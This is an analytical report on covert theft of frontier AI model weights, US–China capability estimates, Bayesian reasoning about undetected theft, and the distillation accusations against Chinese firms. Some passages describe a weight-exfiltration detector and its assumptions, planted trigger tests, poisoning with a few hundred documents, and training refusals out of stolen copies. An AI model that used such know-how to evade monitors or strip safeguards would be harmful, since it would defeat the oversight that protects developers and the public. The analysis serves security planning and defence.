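# Covert theft of AI models, uncertainty about rival capabilities and worst-case planning

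## Model weights, theft and what each state knows

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training and that hold its abilities. Developers store them as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, so both governments and criminals have reason to steal the weights of the best models. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a state whose companies lead in AI may not know whether a rival state has a copy of their best model. It has to judge the rival's strength without knowing. In the public debate, the leader is nearly always the United States and the rival China, though any two states could be in the same position.

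Covert theft here means stealing model weights and concealing the theft, whether or not the victim comes to suspect it. Doubt about whether a theft has occurred matters because a state's estimate of what its rival has helps determine how much it spends, which exports it blocks and how fast it pushes its own companies.

### What a copy is worth

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) described the weights as combining all the expensive inputs: training data, improvements in method, and compute (the chips, power and data centers needed to train and run AI models). It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures date from 2023–24 and now look small. Relaying a Financial Times report, the Greek news site Newsit, in *OpenAI και Anthropic*, puts the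 investment behind the strongest models in the billions of dollars and adds that a thief could get much of the capability without paying for the development.

Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Besides the weights, RAND named only two things a thief needs: compute to run the model and the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. A thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

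That list is about right for someone who wants to use the model, but too short for a state that wants to match its rival, mainly because of the amount of compute that takes. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from late 2026, puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If China had a perfect copy of the best American model, and both countries gave the same share of equally suitable chips to running it, China could run about one-sixteenth as many copies. The shortfall might hardly matter for a job that a single copy can do, but it would matter a great deal for work that goes faster with thousands of copies in parallel, as a lot of research might. So a state that knows its rival has its model still doesn't know whether the rival can do as much with it.

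A state that steals a model also needs people to fit it to chips it was not built for, keep it running at scale, and rebuild the software around it. RAND's list does not include this labor. States with a strong AI industry of their own already have people who can do this work, while others would struggle.

A stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the owner keeps improving the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If progress continues at close to that pace, a stolen copy soon becomes outdated, and the thief must steal again or learn to improve the model without the owner.

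The time gained by stealing a model depends on the rival's lag, the number of months by which its best model trails the leader's. 80,000 Hours puts China's lag at about six and a half months. If that is right, a stolen copy of the best model already on sale would move China forward by roughly half a year. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and by its own account hastily written post, makes the same point about price, that stolen weights add little where freely available models are only a couple of months behind.

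Banerjee sees more value in models that a company uses internally and has not released. His example is a future model that makes AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor, though it would still need chips for the experiments. The objection about dated copies is much weaker in this case, because the thief would use the copy to build its successor. Outsiders also know least about unreleased models, so the theft of one is harder to account for in an estimate.

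Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor customers. Banerjee points out that a thief could train the refusals away, and no company would be monitoring the stolen copy's use. A victim assessing what the copy could do therefore has to consider the model without its safeguards.

### Other ways to get a rival's abilities

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. It is an ordinary technique that developers use to make smaller versions of large models for their own use, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) explains. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model. In September 2026 three US agencies accused Chinese firms of doing this, and China rejected the charge, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

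American officials also call distillation theft, which blurs a difference that matters for estimates of rival capabilities. A distiller never holds the original model. It pays to train a new model that copies some of the original's abilities, and it can learn only from answers that it or someone else has collected. If a model's owner has never let outsiders use it, a distiller has no answers to learn from, but a thief could still take the weights.

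Research methods are another target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Weights can sit on a few guarded servers, but methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and they can leak in a conversation. Mint's *AI national security threat* mentions a former Google engineer convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China.

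A thief who steals only the methods must still pay for training, but can go on building new models. Stealing only the weights provides a strong model today, with limited means of improving it. The two kinds of theft can overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, and Banerjee suspects that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the other secrets too.

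When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone knows that anyone can get a copy, so states don't have to guess whether a rival has access to the model. RAND therefore saw no value in guarding particular copies of a published model. 80,000 Hours says most Chinese companies publish their best models, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. So uncertainty about theft mostly concerns American models for now, but it would extend to Chinese ones if Chinese companies or the Chinese state began withholding their best models.

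### Five cases

A theft either happened or it did not, and the victim may believe in it, doubt it or rule it out. Five combinations matter here. The last column adds what the rival is likely to think about the victim's state of mind. ("Victim" is loose wording for the cases without a theft; it means the state that owns the model.)

| Case | Did a theft happen? | What the victim believes | What the rival probably thinks |
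|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuspected theft | Yes | There was no theft | The victim has not noticed |
| True suspicion | Yes | There may have been a theft; no confirmation | The victim may have guessed, or may not |
| False suspicion | No | There may have been a theft; no confirmation | The victim has no reason to worry |
| Open theft | Yes | There was a theft | The victim knows |
| Justified confidence | No | There was no theft, and the grounds are good | The victim has no reason to worry |

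The victim cannot see the second column, so it acts on the third. A state that has lost its weights without suspecting anything behaves just like a state that has rightly ruled theft out. Both feel safe and take no special measures. Theft that the victim does not suspect at all causes no alarm until something reveals it, but it can still do harm, because the victim underrates its rival and may enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided.

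A government may also suspect a theft that never happened. Suppose, for illustration, that its analysts look at ambiguous evidence and put the chance of theft at 30 percent. The government will order the same precautions whether or not a stolen copy exists, because it has the same evidence in either case. A state could therefore prevent every theft and still be alarmed, if it had no way of knowing that it had succeeded.

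The rival's beliefs about the victim complicate this. A thief that feels sure nobody has noticed may mistake the victim's new precautions for unprovoked hostility. If it wrongly thinks the victim has found out, it may prepare for a punishment that nobody is planning. An innocent rival knows that it has no copy, so the other side's talk of theft can easily sound like a pretext.

The victim may also confirm a theft but say nothing, for instance to protect its source. Both states then know about the theft, so it is literally open theft, but the thief still acts as if the victim didn't know. For open theft to calm anyone, the thief presumably has to know that the victim knows.

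### The security dilemma and misperception

A security dilemma arises when what one state does for its own safety makes another state less safe. The political scientist John Herz, who coined the term, argued in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) that groups with no authority above them gather power to escape the power of others, which makes the others less secure and forces them to "prepare for the worst". The historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at a similar idea in 1951. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, explain that Butterfield traced the problem to people's inability to see how their own peaceful intentions could look threatening from outside. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but such a fleet inevitably threatened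 any state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Before the First World War, the British saw the danger that Germany's new navy posed to them but often overlooked the danger that their own navy posed to Germany.

Misperception is a broader notion. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) uses the word for inaccurate inferences, miscalculations of consequences and misjudgments about how others will react. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, distinguishes misperceptions of capabilities from misperceptions of intentions and lists ways they can lead to war, including arms races, preemptive strikes and failure to prepare. An unsuspected theft leads to an underestimate of a rival's capability, and a false suspicion can lead to an overestimate. But a suspicion that turns out to be false may still have been reasonable. Jervis observes that someone who gives an event a 90 percent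 chance may have judged soundly even if it doesn't happen. Similarly, a government that put the chance of theft at 30 percent and later learned that there had been none may have read its evidence well. It would have been mistaken if the evidence supported only 3 percent, or if officials began to treat 30 percent as a certainty.

A state that suspects a rival has stolen its model has to guess both whether the rival has the capability and what it wants to do with it, whereas the British and the Germans could see each other's fleets and argued about what the ships were for. Booth and Wheeler split the security dilemma into a dilemma of interpretation (what does the other side have, and what does it want?) and a dilemma of response (should we deter or reassure?). A state that cannot settle the interpretation still has to choose a response, and it might restrict chip exports or hurry its next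 model into military use. The rival sees those steps whether or not it has stolen anything, and may respond with its own, starting a spiral.

How strongly a state reacts should depend on how much harm it would suffer if it were wrong. Jervis argues in the 1978 article that states able to survive being cheated need not act on the first ambiguous sign of a threat. His example is the American debate about a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. The argument about stolen AI models involves the same disagreement. The victim can wait for better evidence if a rival with a copy would be a nuisance for six months, but even a small probability of theft looks intolerable if a copy could decide the contest.

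Intuitively, states may be more dangerous to each other when they are unsure whether a theft has occurred than when they know the worst. A victim that knows which model was stolen can plan for that model, whereas a suspected theft could involve anything from no model at all to the victim's best one. But confirmation can also add to the danger. A state that only suspects a theft can still hope that its lead is intact, and it has no proven injury to avenge. Once both sides know of the theft, the victim loses that hope and the thief has reason to expect retaliation.

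## Why a theft can stay hidden and cannot be ruled out

Copying a developer's weights leaves the originals in place, so the theft stays hidden unless someone notices the copying or the thief's later use of the copy reveals it. Neither is certain when the thief is a capable state.

### A copy in use

If a Chinese company sold access to a stolen American model, the American developer could buy access and compare it with its own. But a government could keep the copy on a closed network and use it to write software, look for flaws in other countries' computer systems or help with research on its next model. Outsiders would see at most the results, such as better Chinese models a year later.

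AI models can improve for many reasons. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional advisory commission on China that the country also recruits foreign researchers and that its companies have smuggled billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. He called Chinese AI systems impressively capable, regardless of how much of that capability is due to theft. A sudden improvement is therefore weak evidence that model weights were stolen.

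Anyone can examine the models published by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but there is still no agreement on how much of their ability came from elsewhere. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), US agencies object that this figure leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distilling American models. Outsiders could not examine a model that a ministry ran in private, so its origins would be even harder to establish.

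An owner who suspects that a model is a copy of its own can run an ownership test, which looks for either a fingerprint or a planted trigger. A fingerprint is a pattern of answers peculiar to one model. A planted trigger is an odd input that the owner has trained its model to answer in a prearranged way, so a copy should give the same answer. Planting a trigger may take few documents; Lohn mentions American studies in which 250 were enough. But the owner has to question the suspect model to run either test, and it can't do that if a state keeps the copy on a closed network. The owner's government would then need a spy or a defector to learn of the copy.

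The test results could also mislead. A rival whose commercial models pass every test may still be running a stolen model in private. A distilled model may pick up some of the original's behavior, so a partial match does not prove that anyone copied the weights.

American agencies can't test the models a Chinese ministry runs internally, and China has the same problem with American models. When Lohn testified in April 2026, outsiders could not freely try Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill in cybersecurity. He remarked that China would have to steal it to learn what it could do.

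### Catching the copying

The thief must still copy the weights out of the company's servers. Weights are large, and the data that normally leaves those servers is fairly predictable, which helps the defender. But a company that sells its model's answers has to send out an enormous amount of data every day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) covers only this route and examines how much data a thief who controls the server could hide in the answers.

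The detector relies on a language model's answers being almost reproducible. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and a random draw picks one. If the company records the request, the answer and the seed (the number that fixes the random draw), it can run the request again and should get nearly the same answer. Small differences remain because chips add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which changes the rounding. A separate, trusted server repeats a random sample of the requests, estimates how likely each recorded token was to come from an honest run, and flags any that are too unlikely.

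On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a published model, the detector cut the information a thief could send out unnoticed to less than 0.5 percent of what was possible without it. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, covertly stealing a one-terabyte model from a company that sends out about a terabyte of data a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

Two hundred days is about six and a half months, roughly the lag that 80,000 Hours gives for China. If that lag held, a thief who stayed below the threshold would finish copying the model at about the time its own industry had matched it. A thief who copied faster would risk discovery. The method therefore ensures that a theft by this route is either slow or detectable, but not that the owner will detect it.

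The promise also depends on several assumptions:

- No one takes the weights by another route. The method offers no protection against physical theft of the machines, for example.
- The server that repeats the requests is honest, and any tampering with the logs would show.
- The thief can neither predict nor influence which requests the server will check.
- Every answer that leaves the data center belongs to a recorded request.

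The detector also raises false alarms. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1 percent, while its introduction gives 0.01 percent. A million checks would produce 100 false alarms at 0.01 percent and 10,000 at 1 percent. Software bugs set off the detector too. Rinberg and colleagues count this as a benefit because the company learns about the bug, but a security team then has more alarms to explain before it can tell a government that a foreign state was responsible. And a detector installed this year can't show whether anyone stole the weights last year.

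### What silence is worth

Suppose a company has been watching its systems and has noticed nothing. How much should that reassure its government?

Suppose a government initially sees a 20 percent chance that a rival has stolen a particular model's weights, and that the defenders would notice half of all thefts. Out of 100 such situations, 20 involve a theft, and the defenders notice 10 of them. Nobody raises an alarm in the other 90, which consist of 10 unnoticed thefts and 80 cases with no theft. If the government hears no alarm, it should put the chance of theft at 10 in 90, or about 11 percent.

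If *p* is the initial probability of theft and *d* is the chance that the defenders would notice one, the probability of theft given that they have noticed nothing is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

| Chance that defenders would notice a theft | Probability of theft after silence, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 96% | 1% | 4% |
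| 99% | 0.2% | 1% |

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has been stolen, and the defenders have detected no theft. For that to lower the estimate below 1 percent, the defenders would have to be able to notice about 96 percent of thefts. If the government starts at 50 percent, they would have to notice about 99 percent.

These inputs are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that no alarm sounds unless a theft has happened. If an alarm also sounded in one out of ten cases without a theft, the probability of theft after silence would rise only slightly, from 11 to 12 percent. But alarms would become much less reliable. Of 18 alarms, 10 would be real, so a government that heard one would be only 56 percent sure of a theft.

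The detection rate is hard to estimate because defenders can count only the thefts they find. They can stage mock thefts, but the attackers they hire may be less skilled than a foreign intelligence service or use different methods. Suppose the government thinks its defenders are equally likely to have a detection rate of 98 percent or 50 percent. On average, they would miss 26 percent of thefts, so detecting nothing would lower the estimated chance that a theft had occurred from 20 percent to about 6 percent. If the government were sure of the 98 percent rate, the estimate would fall to about half a percent.

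A country may also have several laboratories with models worth stealing. If each of five laboratories had a remaining 2.4 percent chance of having lost a model, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one had lost a model would be about 12 percent. The possibility of theft also has to be assessed again for every new model.

The example so far has treated the company and the government as one, but the company watches the servers and the government estimates the chance that a theft has occurred. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI (Harris and Harris, 2025), quotes a former researcher who says the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". Lohn described the incident-reporting requirements in California's and New York's AI laws as generic, and suggested that a federal agency might order developers at least to report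 breaches. If a company noticed half of all thefts and told the government about four-fifths of those, the government would hear of only 40 percent, and hearing nothing would leave its estimate at 13 percent.

The public presumably hears of even fewer thefts, because companies want to protect their reputations and governments want to protect their sources. If one theft in five became public, someone who put the chance of a theft at 20 percent and heard of none should lower that estimate only to about 17 percent. So the lack of a publicly confirmed case is, by itself, weak evidence that no theft has happened.

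### How well the laboratories are guarded

The starting probability depends partly on how hard a theft would be. RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels for model weights. Rinberg and colleagues summarize each level by the attackers it would probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 most professionals looking for an easy target, and level 3 criminal syndicates or insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most cyber-capable institutions. At level 5, a developer could plausibly claim to stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations too.

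On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. According to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the claim, and neither company responded immediately. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) instead puts both companies below level 3. In either case, nobody could count on these companies to stop a leading state's intelligence service.

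The laboratories appear to take the threat seriously. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). But neither this hiring nor weak security shows that a theft took place, since companies also hire security staff as a precaution and weak security only makes a theft more likely.

The likelihood of theft also depends on motive. Lohn thought that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that these were growing as the best models became useful for finding flaws in software. He warned against assuming that China wants what American companies want. American developers are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while Chinese companies give away models that are good enough for many purposes. China also blocks American AI services at home, and as of April it had not bought the American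 chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Theft is still possible, particularly by an intelligence service that wants a model for hacking, but an analyst can't infer that China has the weights just because it could steal them. The public evidence supports a wide range of starting probabilities.

### Claims that China is already inside

Harris and Harris go much further, writing that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). They spent 12 months on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former cyber operators, and researchers and executives at the laboratories. They also draw on an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024, in which laboratory insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If that is accurate,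 weight theft is routine and the 20 percent in the example above is far too low.

The insiders are anonymous, though, and Harris and Harris do not say which models were stolen, when, or how anyone found out. One researcher described a running joke that his laboratory was the leading Chinese one, "because probably all of our [stuff] is being spied on". The word "probably" suggests that the staff suspected spying but did not know of it. To show that such fears were justified, Harris and Harris list public cases, including attempts to trick OpenAI employees by email, a former Google engineer's theft of trade secrets and Chinese hackers' theft of a cryptographic key from Microsoft. These are serious cases of espionage, but none is a theft of model weights. The public version of the report is redacted, so there may be stronger evidence that readers can't check.

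Perrigo adds in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that Harris and Harris learned of one attack on a top American technology company's AI data center in which the attackers stole intellectual property. He identifies neither the company nor the stolen property. An OpenAI spokesperson told him that the report's claims about its security "appear outdated". Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found the general worry reasonable because criminal gangs had already accessed the chipmaker Nvidia's intellectual property, and China's intelligence services are far more capable.

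"Penetrated" could also mean several things. A spy on the staff may read internal messages without access to the weights, and a hacker who reaches the right server may fail to get the files out. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports no evidence for the figure beyond his view that the companies vet staff too lightly. He warned that spies could take a model at any time, but did not say that they had taken one.

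The Google case is much better established. US prosecutors indicted the engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* recounts, and he was convicted in January 2026. The case proves that an insider at a leading AI company stole its secrets to benefit China. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. Press coverage of letters that Democratic congressman Ro Khanna sent on September 30, 2026 included the remark that few cases of weight theft are known. The arithmetic above suggests that the public record would look about the same whether there had been very few thefts or several that the victims had missed or kept quiet about.

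### The distillation accusations

American officials have made far more specific accusations about distillation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mainly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

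The agencies say Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train two of its own, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Help Net Security reports that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. Investigators can be this specific because a distiller has to send requests to the victim's model, usually through the victim's own service or a reseller's, and those requests leave records. Someone who has copied the weights can run them without contacting the owner again.

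The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them, and CyberScoop says leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it. The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Records of requests can show that distillation took place and on what scale, but not how good the Chinese models would have been without it.

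The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly found, in a joint report dated November 20, that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The report has a classified annex, so the public can't assess all the material behind it.

China rejected the September advisory within a day. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who attributed the country's progress in AI to "self-reliance and strength". It also reports that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. Four of the accused companies did not immediately respond to AP. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, adds that the commerce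 ministry said that the allegations lacked a legal basis and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation.

The ministry is partly right about the law. Lohn told the commission in April that it was uncertain whether American statutes on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distilling someone else's model. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, and object to how the Chinese companies use it and to the scale. But saying that everyone distills only defends the practice, and is not evidence that the six companies didn't do what the agencies describe.

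Beijing's denial is weak evidence, since it would presumably have denied the accusations whether or not they were true. A denial of stealing weights would be weak evidence for the same reason, and an innocent China would find it even harder to clear itself of that charge. Even if it opened its known models to inspection, Washington could still wonder whether a copy was running somewhere else.

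## How suspected theft widens estimates of a rival's capability

A government has two kinds of evidence about a rival's AI. It can test the models the rival has released, and it can count the rival's resources for building models, such as chips, power and engineers. Its analysts then infer what the rival may be keeping private. If the rival stole a model and ran it in private, this evidence would barely change.

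### From chips to capability

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, downloads Chinese models whose weights are public and gives them the same tasks as American models. It then fits a statistical model used in school testing, treating AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that AI model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's capability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The chance is 50% when capability equals difficulty. CAISI measures China's lag as the time since the best American model had the capability score that the best Chinese model has now.

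When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. Based on their scores, OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-5.5, had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task.

Counting a rival's inputs is a less direct way to estimate its capability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that compute is the most important factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, because it limits how large a model they can train, how many experiments they can run and how many users they can serve. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined. Talent is harder to quantify. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that more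 of them now stay there, but nobody can say how many months this takes off China's lag.

Even without theft, a rival's capability is hard to estimate from its inputs. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on compute alone, but tests show a lag of about six and a half months. It attributes the difference to distillation, citing an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap and has the same effect as quadrupling China's chips. Epoch AI is less sure, calling the evidence patchy. It thinks distillation may reduce the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

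Distillation may well explain all of the missing six and a half months. But clever engineering, uncounted chips or stolen weights could account for some of them, and an analyst who looked only at chips and test scores couldn't tell these causes apart.

Unreleased models are the hardest part of a rival's capability to estimate. Analysts have to extrapolate from the models a country has released and the resources it has for building more, and neither government wants to help them. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) remarks that the true state of the competition rarely shows until an event reveals it, as DeepSeek's release of its R1 model did in January 2025. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that China quite possibly has very good models in private (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju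 et al., 2026) warns that an adversary may find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small data center.

Analysts can still use a rival's inputs to rule out some capabilities. Training a leading model takes a large cluster of chips running for months, so a rival without such a cluster presumably hasn't trained such a model. But the rival may have stolen a model trained on the owner's cluster, so analysts could correctly estimate what it can train and still underestimate what it has.

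### How far behind is China?

The published estimates mostly fall between four and nine months:

- Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap was never shorter than four months or longer than 14. The models in its comparison run to December 2025.
- CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a stronger Chinese model, released in June. It was about as capable overall as an American model from December, and about as good at cybersecurity as one from February, which makes the lag six months overall and four in cybersecurity.
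- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, according to NDTV. For most of 2025 it had been six to ten.
- David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said in June 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead.
- The six and a half months from 80,000 Hours is the newest figure and covers dozens of tests.

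The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with American models that were two months old, rather than eight. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and included some that no developer could have trained for. In one of these, which required rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a public set of difficult science questions, the scores were 90 and 96 percent, but good models all score so high on that test that it can't measure much of a gap.

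The lag also depends on the task. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the best American models at designing web pages and other front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said this upset policymakers who had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to 12-month lag. But UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested the same model on cyber tasks and found that it performed significantly below the newest American models. The cyber result matters much more to a government worried about hacking.

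The estimated lag also depends on how catching up is defined. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* compares models with published weights, many of them Chinese, with those that companies keep closed. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better, which gives a lag of four months. A stricter rule, based on the open model's best single estimate, gives six months from the same scores.

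The estimated gap also depends on when it is measured. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one company finds a better method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. A lag measured just after an American release will therefore look longer than one measured just before. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the Substack author scaling01, also distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now from how long the laggard will need to reach today's leader. The published figures measure the first. A government making plans would prefer the second, but *How far behind are open models?* points out that only the first can be determined today.

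Less precise descriptions differ even more. President Trump says the United States is beating China "by a lot". Stanford's AI Index found that China had nearly closed the performance gap (The Next Web, 2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) puts the best American models slightly ahead, with a much narrower gap after 2025. All three descriptions may rest on much the same facts, since a small difference in test scores can correspond to half a year of progress.

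Estimates can also be wrong. Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that China and Japan had come closer, and faster, than intelligence agencies expected. Testers can measure the lag only between models they can access, so a secret copy would not affect the result.

### An estimate with two peaks

Suppose American analysts agree that, without theft, China's lag follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of six months and a standard deviation of 1.5 months, which is roughly in line with the published figures. There is then only a 5 percent chance that the lag is shorter than 3.5 months. A cautious government might plan on 3.5 months rather than the mean.

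Now suppose that a theft would cut the lag to half a month, because China would have the best American model apart from the last few weeks of improvements. The analysts don't know whether there has been a theft, so their estimate has two peaks, a broad one around six months and a narrow one at half a month, with almost nothing in between. The second peak can be narrow because the Americans can test their own model, so they know better what a copy could do than what China's private models can do.

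If *p* is the probability of theft, the mean lag is 6 − 5.5*p* months, so each additional percentage point shortens it by less than two days. The 5th percentile of the lag changes very differently as *p* rises.

| Chance of theft | Mean lag (months) | 5th percentile (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 2.4% | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| 3% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 6% | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 11% | 5.4 | 0.5 |

Ranking 1,000 equally likely situations from the shortest lag to the longest shows why. The 5th percentile is the 50th situation. At a 3 percent chance of theft, the first 30 involve theft, and the 50th is a case without theft that has an unusually short lag of 2.9 months. At 6 percent, the first 60 involve theft, so the 50th does as well, and its lag is half a month. Doubling the suspected chance of theft therefore shortens the average lag by five days and the cautious 5th-percentile estimate by more than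 two months.

Two of the rows use the probabilities that silence left in the earlier example: 11 percent if the defenders would notice half of all thefts, and 2.4 percent if they would notice nine out of ten. To get below the 5 percent line from the same starting point of 20 percent, they would have to notice about 79 percent. And even a 2.4 percent chance at each of five laboratories, about 12 percent in all, puts the cautious figure back at half a month. (This assumes that a copy from any of the five would be about equally good.)

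The sudden drop is partly an effect of choosing the 5th percentile. A government that used the 10th percentile would get 3.4 months at a 6 percent chance of theft, compared with 4.1 with no suspicion, and would see the drop only when suspicion reached 10 percent. Officials who see only the cautious figure may think they have learned something dramatic about China when only a small probability has changed.

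The drop is also gentler if the analysts are unsure what a theft would achieve. The thief might have taken an older model or might struggle to run it. If theft would leave China zero to three months behind, with every value equally likely, the cautious estimate is about 3 months at a 3 percent chance of theft, 2.2 at 6 percent and 1.3 at 11 percent. The cautious estimate still falls much more than the mean, which barely changes.

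The effect of suspecting one particular theft also fades with time. Three months after the theft, an unimproved copy is 3.5 months behind, and the cautious estimate at 6 percent returns to about 3.5 months, the same as with no suspicion. This holds only if the thief hasn't stolen the next model or used the first copy to build something better.

An average is a poor summary here. A lag of 5.7 months is wrong if there was a theft and slightly off if there wasn't, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell that the estimate includes a 6 percent chance of near-parity. Analysts would do better to report the two cases separately, with the probability of each. Whether to plan on the cautious figure is a separate decision.

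### How much compute a thief could hide

The half-month figure describes the best model China could run. The amount of work China could get out of that model depends on compute, so the number of chips it has, including any it has hidden, limits how bad the theft case can be.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how well inspectors could find undeclared data centers under an international AI agreement. They start from Epoch AI's records of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough ceiling on the size of any hidden cluster. If all of those chips were in China, which nobody has shown, the number attributed to the country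 would nearly double, and the American advantage in computing power would shrink from sixteenfold to perhaps eightfold.

Sales records, building permits and whistleblowers can reveal where a rival keeps its chips, but small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Satellite images can show cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a yardstick, draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a fairly small building. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Electricity records can help because a data center's power use stays flat day and night, but a foreign government would need the local utility to share them.

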